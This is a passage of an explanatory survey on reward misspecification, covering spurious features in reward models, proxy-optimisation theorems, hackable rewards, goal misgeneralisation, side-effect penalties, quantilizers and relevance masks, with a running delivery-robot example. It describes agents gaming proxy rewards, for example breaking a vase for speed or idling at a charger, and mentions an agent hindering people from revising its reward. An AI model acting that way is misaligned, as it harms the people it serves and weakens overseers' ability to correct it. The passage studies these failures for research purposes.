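| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial loss helped most when there were only a few mismatched examples. When there were none, all three models did little better than guessing, and the adversarial model did worst. The method also needs a label for each rater's objective, which developers rarely have. In this experiment, the labels for the mismatched pairs were synthetic.

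### Can choices alone separate causes from companions?

CausalRM claims to make the separation without such labels, but no term in its loss identifies which features are causes. If length helps predict choices, the choice loss favors encoding it in the causal part, and the adversary has the same effect by removing it from the non-causal part. Only the information penalty on the causal part discourages this.

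The loss doesn't explain why CausalRM mostly ignored the misleading phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, a model that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would predict 80% of the training choices. That is better than CausalRM's 72.3% on normal test data, so a model that simply fitted the choices as well as possible would use the phrase. The information penalties seem to matter, because accuracy on the test with the phrase fell from 70.6% to 46.0% without them.

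Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable, up to a reversible change of coordinates. The theorem assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary while the effect of the causal ones stays the same. It also assumes that the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment, but the training loss never compares environments, so it doesn't enforce this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general.

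Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that two kinds of extra information would be enough, under further technical conditions. One is a measurement of the spurious attribute, such as the length of each answer. The other is a set of raters with different biases, whose rewards each depend on some of the features. With such raters, the method recovers the features that all of them use. These are the genuine features only if every rater uses every genuine feature and no spurious feature sways all of them. If a confident tone impresses every rater, nothing in the data distinguishes it from a genuine reason to prefer an answer.

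Removing a feature that a developer has named can also shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on an existing reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Neither side effect occurred without the length penalty.

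Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction succeeded or just moved the bias to another feature, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Developers therefore have to examine what the trained policy writes. By this standard, CausalRM's results on the accuracy of trained policies are stronger evidence than its length test, which used recorded solutions.

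### When people value the "spurious" feature

In the mathematics data, the preferred solution is always the correct one, so length is spurious by construction. In conversation, length often matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A reward model that ignored length could not reward the right length for either.

Other qualities can also vary with length. When Ng and colleagues (2025) use a measurement of length, they count every feature that varies with it as spurious, which would usually include completeness. Lamparth and colleagues are more cautious. Their definition may class length as relevant when it correlates with the true reward, because several other qualities can affect a judgement through length.

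The methods differ in what they require besides the choices, and in how they could lose something that people value.

| Method | Extra information | How it could lose a valued feature |
|---|---|---|
| Removing distractors (Tien and colleagues) | list of irrelevant variables | somebody lists it by mistake |
| IMPEC | answers to selected questions | it never varies independently in the recordings |
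| CausalRM | none in training, several environments for the theorem | it adds too little to the prediction of choices |
| Adversarial model (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar) | each rater's objective | it gives away the objective |
| Ng and colleagues (2025), measured attribute | measurement of the spurious attribute | it varies with that attribute |
| Ng and colleagues (2025), several raters | who made each choice | some raters ignore it |

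The last row would matter for the delivery robot. If three customers compare its runs and only one notices the vase, the vase will not be among the features they share, so the method will discard it along with each customer's private biases.

An engineer who lists floor colour as irrelevant could also remove something customers care about, as with the red tiles that marked a stairwell. If colour is still among the inputs, people's choices between runs that differ only in the colour of the tiles they cross would show whether they care about it. The equivalent test for written answers needs a pair that differs only in length, which somebody would have to produce on purpose.

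## Variables the reward leaves out and the designer's goal

Suppose the data vary enough, the sparsity penalty has the right weight, and the learned graph contains exactly the true reward parents. The graph then shows what the reward signal depends on, but it shows what the intended goal depends on only if the signal expressed that goal. The delivery robot's coded reward leaves out the vase, so the mask's zero for the vase is correct. GRD's "true goal" can refer only to this signal, and more data about the signal would only confirm the zero.

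The harm from the omission depends on what the robot does. In the previous section's pair of runs, the coded reward is 1 point higher for the faster run, which breaks the vase. A designer who would give up 5 points to keep the vase prefers the careful run by 4 points. If the vase stood against the wall, away from the fastest route, leaving it out of the formula would do no harm.

### Extreme values

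In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general case of a system that optimises a function of n variables while its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a very bad result, as King Midas did. Just before this passage, in lines that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, Russell wrote that human values are at best very difficult to pin down. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* by Lanier (2014), who thought the mythology around AI more harmful than the algorithms.

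The delivery robot's reward masks keep k = 3 of its n = 7 variables. The other four are not all at risk in the same way, which is why the word "often" matters. The robot needs its battery to reach the door, so a good policy will keep enough charge for the trip even though charge is not in the reward. Speed is not in the reward either, and the robot will drive as fast as the penalty on its motors makes worthwhile. Charge and speed are reward ancestors, so they take whatever values serve the reward, which may or may not be extreme. The vase is not an ancestor, and its survival depends on whether protecting it uses up something that the reward does depend on, such as time.

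In a small example of such a trade-off, a designer has 100 units of a resource to divide between x and y, and values the outcome at √x + √y. The best division is 50 each, which gives a value of 14.1. An agent told to maximise x alone allocates all 100 units to x, which gives 10. The table also shows the results if the designer's utility is ln x + ln y instead.

| y | x | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
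| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 99 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.99 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9999 | 10.0 | −4.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | −∞ |

With square roots, the agent can never make the designer lose more than about 4.1 points. With logarithms, the designer loses another 4.6 points each time the agent cuts y by a factor of 100, while x hardly changes. This loss has no limit, although the agent gains almost nothing from the last few cuts.

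Both losses come from the shared budget. If x and y had separate budgets of 50 each, raising x to 50 would take nothing from y, so an agent that maximised x would have no reason to lower y.

### The theorem and its conditions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved general versions of these results. In its model, a person's utility U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A robot maximises a *proxy* utility that depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. The shared constraint is that a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound, such as zero for the amounts in the example.

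Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees in the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't yet show that the final state is bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their second theorem concerns how bad it can get. Pick any utility level, however low, and any proxy of this kind. If the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough, full optimisation of the proxy eventually takes true utility down to the chosen level or below it. The theorem guarantees this for all levels and all such proxies if and only if

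for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact

Compact here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.

The logarithm example meets the condition once we use the variables a = ln x and b = ln y. Utility is then a + b, and the constraint is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 100. Neither a nor b can exceed 4.6, so if their sum is at least 0, neither can be below −4.6, and the set is bounded. The same reasoning works for any other u. The second theorem doesn't apply to the square-root example, because utility there can't go below zero, but the first theorem still does and correctly predicts that y ends at zero.

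Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The simulation represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. When the system optimised revenue and engagement quality, overall utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level. The same eventually happened with every other pair.

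Under the theorem, adding one missing variable to a reward model's parents doesn't remove the guarantee of harm if another is still missing and can fall far enough. The theorem covers only attributes that the person cares about, so it applies to the vase but not to floor colour, which could go to any extreme without harm.

### Worse than ideal or worse than before

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for the second. Neth points out that this condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The square-root example is such a case. Neth also objects that the second theorem only shows what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be.

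His own example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero. Utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but raises it slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if both start at 2.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. In the square-root example, Minimal Balance always holds because the best division is 50 each. Actual Balance holds only if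 the designer starts with a utility above 10. A start of 80 and 20 meets this condition. A start of 4 and 9, with 87 units unused, does not, because even an agent that maximises x alone raises the utility from 5 to 10.

The delivery robot example fails Actual Balance when the vase is worth 5 points. A robot that stands still 3 metres from the door for four steps has a return of −12, and the designer values the careless delivery at −10.6, so the designer prefers a careless robot to one that never moves, though a careful robot would be better still. If the vase were worth 20 points, the careless delivery would be worth −25.6 and the designer would do better to switch the robot off.

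Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also measure harm against the value of what would have happened without the agent, which they call the baseline value. In one of their examples, a robot knocks over a vase, and they class the result as below the baseline but hardly catastrophic. To measure how close an outcome comes to catastrophe, they use a second reference point, the value of a course of events unconnected to what people want. In their grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the unconnected course is worth 0, so an agent that achieved 7 would be about a tenth of the way to catastrophe. Neither of Neth's conditions separates minor losses from catastrophic ones, because each covers only whether a loss occurs.

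### The right parents with the wrong function

Listing every variable that matters isn't enough either. Suppose the agent in the square-root example maximises 2x + y. Its reward now rises with both variables, as the designer's utility does. But a unit of the budget adds 2 to the reward if it goes to x and 1 if it goes to y, so the agent still puts the whole budget into x, and the designer's utility is still 10.

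In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved a general result about proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently from the designer. The result concerns states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the designer places a low value on one of these states, there is a proxy with all the right attributes whose optimisation leads to a state of equal or lower value to the designer. In the square-root example, these states are the divisions that use the whole budget, and the worst of them is worth 10.

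Another of their examples is a railway junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision. Both sets of values depend on the same two switches, so a causal graph of the agent's reward would look the same as a graph of the people's.

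Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. A proxy with roughly the right shape can do quite well. If the agent maximises √x + ½√y, it gives 80 units to x and 20 to y, and the designer gets 13.4 of the possible 14.1. Giving y half its proper weight therefore loses the designer about 5% of the possible total, while getting the shape wrong as well loses 29%.

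A reward model can also include a parent that it should not have. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that severe misalignment can result even when a proxy gives only a small reward for something that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 points per parcel and needs 50 steps for each one, an average of 2 points per step. If the reward model also gives 5 points for each step at the charging station, the best policy is to stay there forever. A sparse graph that correctly treats battery charge as an ancestor and not a parent would prevent this. Sparsity therefore protects against rewarding the means, but the model may still omit a variable that is part of the goal.

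### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a stricter test that doesn't depend on attributes or budgets. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

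Changing from one policy to another can improve the proxy return and make the true return worse. A proxy that is always zero is unhackable with respect to any true reward, but an agent could learn nothing from it.

Suppose the designer values a delivered parcel at 10 points and an intact vase at 5, and the proxy reward leaves out one of these terms.

| Behaviour | Intended value | Parcel term only | Vase term only |
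|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers carefully | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Delivers and breaks the vase | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stays at its base | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Breaks the vase, delivers nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these four are the only policies, a proxy with just the parcel term is unhackable because it never ranks two policies in the wrong order, though it has two ties. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call this a *simplification*, a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties and changes nothing else. A proxy with just the vase term is hackable because it ranks staying at the base above a careless delivery, while the designer prefers the delivery. For policies like these, dropping a term is safe when its range is smaller than the smallest nonzero difference in the remaining terms.

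The parcel proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A policy under which the robot delivers carefully 60% of the time and otherwise stays at its base is worth 11 to the designer and scores 6 on the proxy. A careless delivery is worth 10 to the designer and scores 10 on the proxy, so the proxy and the intended value rank the two policies in opposite orders. Tiny changes can also move the two values in opposite directions. Raising the chance of delivery by 1 percentage point and lowering the vase's chance of survival by 3 adds 0.1 to the proxy and takes 0.05 from the intended value. Giving the vase less weight doesn't help, because the change in the chance of delivery can be smaller still. As long as policies can vary the dropped term separately from the others, some pair of policies will be ranked in opposite orders. This agrees with Cross and colleagues' summary of the result,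 that essentially no unhackable pairs exist.

So almost every reward with a missing term is hackable, including many that would work well in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the current reward function. Marklund and colleagues add that knowing a reward is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the agent's final policy is beneficial or harmful. An unhackable reward doesn't guarantee a good policy either. The parcel proxy is unhackable on the four policies in the table, but an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer careful delivery to careless delivery, and might break the vase every time.

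### A policy that follows another cue

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is right. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin, which Langosco and colleagues (2022) used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. As Chen and colleagues recount, the coin was always on the right, and agents can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin. Both behaviors earn the same reward in such levels. If the coin is elsewhere, an agent that learned to run to the right may run past it, even though it can still jump and dodge as well as before.

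Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. According to Marklund and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues define it as a policy behaving in a way that looks directed at some goal but earns little of the true reward. A graph of the reward's dependencies could not reveal the problem in CoinRun, because the reward does depend on the coin.

Masking the policy's input can prevent some cases, such as a delivery robot that heads for blue tiles, because a policy that doesn't receive floor colour can't follow it. The same method would not work for CoinRun. The agent's position affects whether it touches the coin, so that position is a reward ancestor and has to stay in the input. A policy that receives the positions of both the agent and the coin can still ignore the coin. The agent in CoinRun also receives images, which have no named variables to mask.

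Another remedy is to change what training optimises. Marklund and colleagues mention that Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training, which maximises average reward, with training that minimises *regret*, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 100. An agent that always runs right averages at least 9.9 points, and one that fetches the coin averages 10. Training that stops within 1% of the best average could produce either agent. Minimising the largest regret over all levels distinguishes them clearly, because running right can lose all 10 points in the unusual level, while fetching the coin loses none.

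This works only if the trainer can produce the unusual levels and estimate the best return in each. If the coin is on the right in every level the trainer can produce, both habits have zero regret. The data then can't separate the coin from its usual place, just as they couldn't separate the robot's laser reading from its wheel count.

### Tasks that need few variables

Some goals, however, do depend on only a few variables. In *Reacher*, the simulated arm has nothing to knock over, and the benchmark defines success by its reward formula. In an empty corridor, three reward parents might also be enough for the delivery robot.

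A reward can leave out a variable the designer cares about and still lead to the best outcome. In another of Neth's examples, the designer values x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. If neither amount can be negative, an agent that maximises y alone chooses x = 0 and y = 5. This gives the designer a value of 10, the highest possible, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x.

This reply holds only if the omitted variables either do not matter or do not compete with the others in every state the policy will reach. That is hard to check for every state. Reacher's reward would work well for a real arm on a bare table, but it would become a poor guide once somebody put a cup of coffee on the table.

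### Correcting the list by hand

Another reply is that people can read a short list of reward parents and notice what is missing. A designer who sees that the reward depends only on distance and motor commands may well think of the vase. This is an advantage over a dense network, and it requires no new data.

Spotting a missing variable this way requires a correct graph, variables with names that people understand, and a reader who knows the intended goal well. It's also harder to think of a variable that should be on a short list than to check whether a listed one belongs there. HumanoidStandup has 376 state dimensions, so if the list had five parents, the reader would have to look through 371 zeros for omissions. If the robot has no sensor for the vase, the vase won't appear in the graph, even as a zero.

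Correcting the mask alone also doesn't correct the reward. Suppose the designer changes the vase's entry from zero to one and retrains the reward model on the same returns. The model can now use the vase, but the returns don't fall when the vase breaks, so the model still has to give the vase no weight to predict them accurately. The designer has to change the reward signal, for example by subtracting 5 points for a broken vase. The new edge should then appear without the designer editing the mask.

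### Changing the reward during use

Designers can also revise a proxy when they see it failing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule is that the proxy should contain the attributes whose *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of the constraint used, is currently highest. In the square-root example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2√x). At 80 and 20, this is about 0.056 for x and 0.112 for y, so the designer should tell the agent to increase y. Utility rises from 13.4 to 14.1 as the division becomes equal, and the designer should stop the agent there. If the designer doesn't check again until y has reached 90, utility will have fallen to 12.6, lower than at the start.

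The guarantee that each revision helps depends on several conditions:

- The agent must be *efficient*, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to in order to raise the ones in the proxy.
- It must change the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.
- The person must be able to observe the state and know which attributes matter most in it.
- The agent must not hinder the person from changing the proxy.

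If the agent is not efficient, it might destroy any amount of an attribute that the reward omits for a tiny gain, so the safest plan is to switch the agent off immediately.

Revising the reward also conflicts with GRD's assumption that the reward function stays fixed. After each change, an engineer would have to recalculate the returns of the stored episodes or discard those episodes, and then learn the reward's parents again. This takes time, and the agent must not do much harm in the meantime.

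### Penalising side effects

A designer can penalise the agent for changing things in general instead of listing everything that matters. Marklund and colleagues explain that these methods usually compare the state with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and subtract points for the difference.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an ideal version, in which the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. If x starts at 50 and y at 20, with 30 units unused, a robot that maximises x without touching y raises the designer's utility from 11.5 to 13.4. It can't reach 14.1, because that requires changing y. They also prove that this restriction, combined with regular revisions of the proxy, leads to the best possible state if utility and the constraint have suitable shapes. But they expect the restriction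 to be hard to implement, since the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown.

A practical penalty needs the right weight. Suppose the delivery robot loses w points for each object it moves or breaks, including the parcel, and compare three behaviours over the same four steps.

| Behaviour | Return | w = 0.5 | w = 3 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful delivery | −6.6 − w | −7.1 | −9.6 | −12.6 |
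| Fast delivery, broken vase | −5.6 − 2w | −6.6 | −11.6 | −17.6 |
| Standing still | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

Careful delivery is best only if w is between 1 and 5.4. Below 1, the robot breaks the vase to save time, and above 5.4 it delivers nothing. The designer could remove the upper limit by exempting the parcel. That requires a list of the changes the designer wants, which is usually much shorter than a list of everything the robot should leave alone.

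Side-effect penalties are hard to combine with sparse reward graphs. A penalty on any change in the state makes almost every variable a reward parent, including those a sparsity penalty is meant to remove. An engineer could instead learn a sparse model of the task reward and add a fixed side-effect penalty afterwards. The policy would then need inputs that the task reward leaves out, such as the vase, so its input mask could no longer come from the task reward alone.

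### Optimising less

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists several works that propose limiting how hard an agent optimises. Cross and colleagues recommend a design called the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top share q of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one.

In the square-root example, suppose the possible actions are all the ways of spending the whole budget, each equally likely. A quantilizer with q at 10% picks at random from the 10% of actions with the highest x, so x falls between 90 and 100. The designer's average utility is then 11.9, compared with 10 under full optimisation. With logarithms, the average is 5.9 instead of minus infinity. A completely random division would do even better, averaging 13.3 with square roots, because x is a very poor proxy here. With a good proxy, quantilizing would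 give up some of the benefit of full optimisation.

A quantilizer's safety depends on the actions it chooses from. If one in 1,000 of the robot's ordinary driving plans breaks the vase, a quantilizer with q set to 10% breaks it at most once in 100 runs on average, even if all the plans that break it are among the fastest. If one ordinary plan in 20 breaks the vase, the limit rises to one run in two.

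## Evidence about what matters from outside the training data

A quantilizer breaks the vase less often, but the vase is still missing from its reward. To add it, an engineer needs evidence that recordings of ordinary deliveries may not contain. Someone can describe the task in words or make examples that differ in one respect, and the robot can run experiments or train in several buildings. Descriptions and constructed examples can show that people care about the vase even if the reward signal ignores it. Experiments and new buildings give better evidence about the signal. They can show that floor colour is irrelevant, but they can't show that the vase matters unless the signal already depends on it.

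### A relevance mask from an instruction

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model produces the mask, which marks the state variables the reward depends on. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. In the paper's task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 variables: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. If a demonstrator swings the arm wide, the reason could be the laptop, the person, or a preference for curved paths. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" identifies the laptop as the reason.

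GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 variables, and marks each variable as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The reward model receives the state s and the instruction ℓ, and training minimises

demonstration loss + λ × E[ Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

The demonstration loss is low when the demonstrated paths have a higher total reward than the alternatives. In the second term, mⱼ is the mask entry for variable j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to that variable. The sum runs over the variables and the states of a demonstration, and E averages over demonstrations. Only irrelevant variables contribute, so this term penalizes the model whenever changing one of them changes the reward. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation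 and 1 on the real robot.

If the reward is linear, with weight wⱼ on variable j, the random number changes the reward by ½|wⱼ| on average. The second term is then the LASSO penalty from Zhou's method, applied only to the variables that GPT-4o ruled out. As with other penalties, its strength depends on the variables' units.

### Soft and hard masks

This penalty acts as a soft mask, because the model can still use a variable marked irrelevant if the demonstrations give enough evidence that it matters. A hard mask, like the one in GRD, multiplies the variable by zero. Hwang and colleagues compared the two using simulated people who could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop or the tilt of the mug. They measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two new trajectories higher.

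With correct masks, the hard and soft versions both beat a baseline that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, the hard version did badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version still beat the baseline. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to wrong zeros in the hard mask, which stop the model from learning about relevant variables. On average, the baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the soft mask to perform comparably.

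They also checked the masks' *precision*, the share of kept variables that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant variables that are kept.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o never dropped a relevant variable, but about one in five of the variables it kept was unnecessary. The ambiguous instructions left out either the object ("Stay away") or what to do about it ("Table"). To clarify them, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrote the instruction to account for the difference. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarification improved precision but slightly lowered recall, perhaps because a wrong guess about the object replaces the relevant variables with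 others.

GPT-4o's perfect recall in this test may not hold for more complicated instructions. The test used six preferences, each about a single object, while the main experiment combined up to five features. If GPT-4o had also kept every relevant variable in the main experiment, wrong zeros in the mask could not explain why the hard mask did so badly.

For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's with correct masks and 44.8% lower with masks from GPT-4o. Hwang and colleagues calculated regret by taking the recorded test trajectory that each reward model scored highest and comparing its true reward with the highest true reward among those trajectories. The result is good evidence that masks help a reward model rank ordinary movements. However, they did not train a policy on the learned reward,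 so the test could not have revealed a failure like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment.

A mask can only reflect what the instruction mentions. If a customer tells the delivery robot to "bring the parcel to the door", the language model will probably mark the vase as irrelevant, even if every demonstrator steers around it. The penalty then counteracts the evidence in the demonstrations. The clarification step is unlikely to help, because its prompt requires GPT-5 to keep the exact wording of the original command. An engineer could instead ask the language model what else in the corridor a person would mind the robot disturbing. This would take very little effort, and most language models would presumably mention the vase.

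### Answers altered in one attribute

Written answers have no list of variables to mask, but a developer can change one quality of an answer and tell the reward model which version is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which builds such pairs automatically. CausalRM instead works with choices people have already made.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should decide how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
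2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one quality better or worse, changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version as preferred.
3. Crome also takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question to each pair, and labels the pair a tie.
4. It keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The tie labels address side effects of the rewriting. A more complete explanation of why water boils is usually longer, so a reward model could attribute the improvement to length. When the same two explanations are paired with a question about the French Revolution, they are equally useless, and the tie label teaches the model not to reward the extra length.

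For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two rewards and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability. It is about 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The printed formula subtracts this term from the total loss, which would encourage large differences, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

Srivastava and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for an idealised case. Every attribute is either present or absent, and the true reward is a sparse quadratic polynomial in the genuine qualities, meaning that few of its terms are nonzero. Suppose a reward model can use accuracy C, relevance V and length L:

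predicted reward = aC + bV + cL + dCV + eCL + fVL

Changing only C from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by a + dV + eL. The terms with b, c and f cancel because V and L are the same in both versions. The true drop doesn't depend on length, so fitting the model to both long and short answers pushes e to zero. Pairs that change only genuine qualities give no information about c, the value of length by itself, but LASSO sets c to zero because a nonzero value wouldn't improve the fit.

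With k genuine qualities, ℓ spurious attributes and m altered pairs, the error in the coefficients is at most roughly

(total size of the true coefficients beyond the largest k or so) × (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ) / m))

If the true reward has only about k terms, the first factor is zero. Spurious attributes matter only through the logarithm, so going from 100 attributes in total to 10,000 doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the square root the same.

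The argument assumes that changing a genuine quality doesn't change any spurious attribute, but in the boiling-water example it does. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason for the ties. Real training also includes the original human choices, in which length and quality are correlated, so c may not stay at zero.

They tested Crome on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows the percent accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and read both answers together. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

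| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

The gains are mostly in safety and reasoning. With Bradley-Terry reward models, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2 points, and it scored lower than RRM on difficult chat (65.8% against 69.2%). On a second benchmark, which rewords the text or adds irrelevant material, Crome was more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

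In another test, each reward model picked the best of N answers from the same language model, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest. At N = 4 the figures were 28% and 14%, so Crome's advantage persisted with stricter selection. Picking the best of N is a mild form of optimisation, so this test is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs.

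Some of the benefit comes from the knowledge in Gemini. When a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the pairs, Crome's average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still ahead of RRM's 82.5%. Crome also depends on the list of qualities, as Masked IRL depends on the instruction, because it creates no altered pairs for an unlisted quality. For the delivery robot, the equivalent of an altered pair is two runs that differ only in whether the vase is broken. A simulator could produce these runs in seconds, but someone would first have to identify the vase as relevant.

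### Letting the agent run experiments

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, reward an agent for finding mistakes in its own causal model. They show that a model can prefer a reliable but misleading clue to a noisy genuine one. Suppose the delivery robot earns one point on reaching a door. Its door sensor misses a share p of arrivals, and a share q of deliveries end at a door with grey tiles instead of blue. Neither the sensor nor the blue tiles give a signal anywhere else. The model predicts the reward as w₁ × sensor + w₂ × blue floor, and the least-squares solution is

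w₁ = q / (p + q − pq) and w₂ = 1 − (1 − p)w₁

With a sensor that misses 10% of arrivals, the weights depend heavily on how often the robot visits grey doors.

| Deliveries to grey doors | Weight on sensor | Weight on blue floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The robot has to visit more grey doors to change the first row. A million more deliveries by the same policy would have no effect on it. If reaching a grey door takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, a random policy will reach one only about once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect sensor (p = 0), one visit to a grey door would be enough in principle.

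Volodin and colleagues define the correct graph as the one with the smallest prediction error under the worst possible policy. A model that relies on the sensor has an expected squared error of 0.1 on arrival at any door. One that relies on floor colour has an error of 1 at a grey door, so the definition favours the sensor. To find policies that expose such errors, they tried three rewards:

- The *edge* reward tests one arrow. If the model has a positive arrow from X to Y, the agent earns X − Y, so it looks for situations where X is high and Y is low. For the arrow from blue floor to reward, the robot would look for blue tiles that pay nothing.
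- The *node* reward pays the agent for setting one variable to a chosen value while keeping everything else much the same.
- The *loss* reward is the model's own prediction error.

Their test was a small grid world where the agent eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. The agent usually picked up a key before it reached the food, and its food reading was noisy, so the model wrongly learned that holding a key improves health. To discover the mistake, the agent had to use up the key on a chest and then eat. Agents that acted randomly or pursued the ordinary reward almost never found the correct graph. The loss reward worked best. The other two rewards worked quickly once they targeted the right edge or node, but they often targeted the wrong one. The researchers designed the variables by hand for a linear model, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a robot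 with a hundred sensors.

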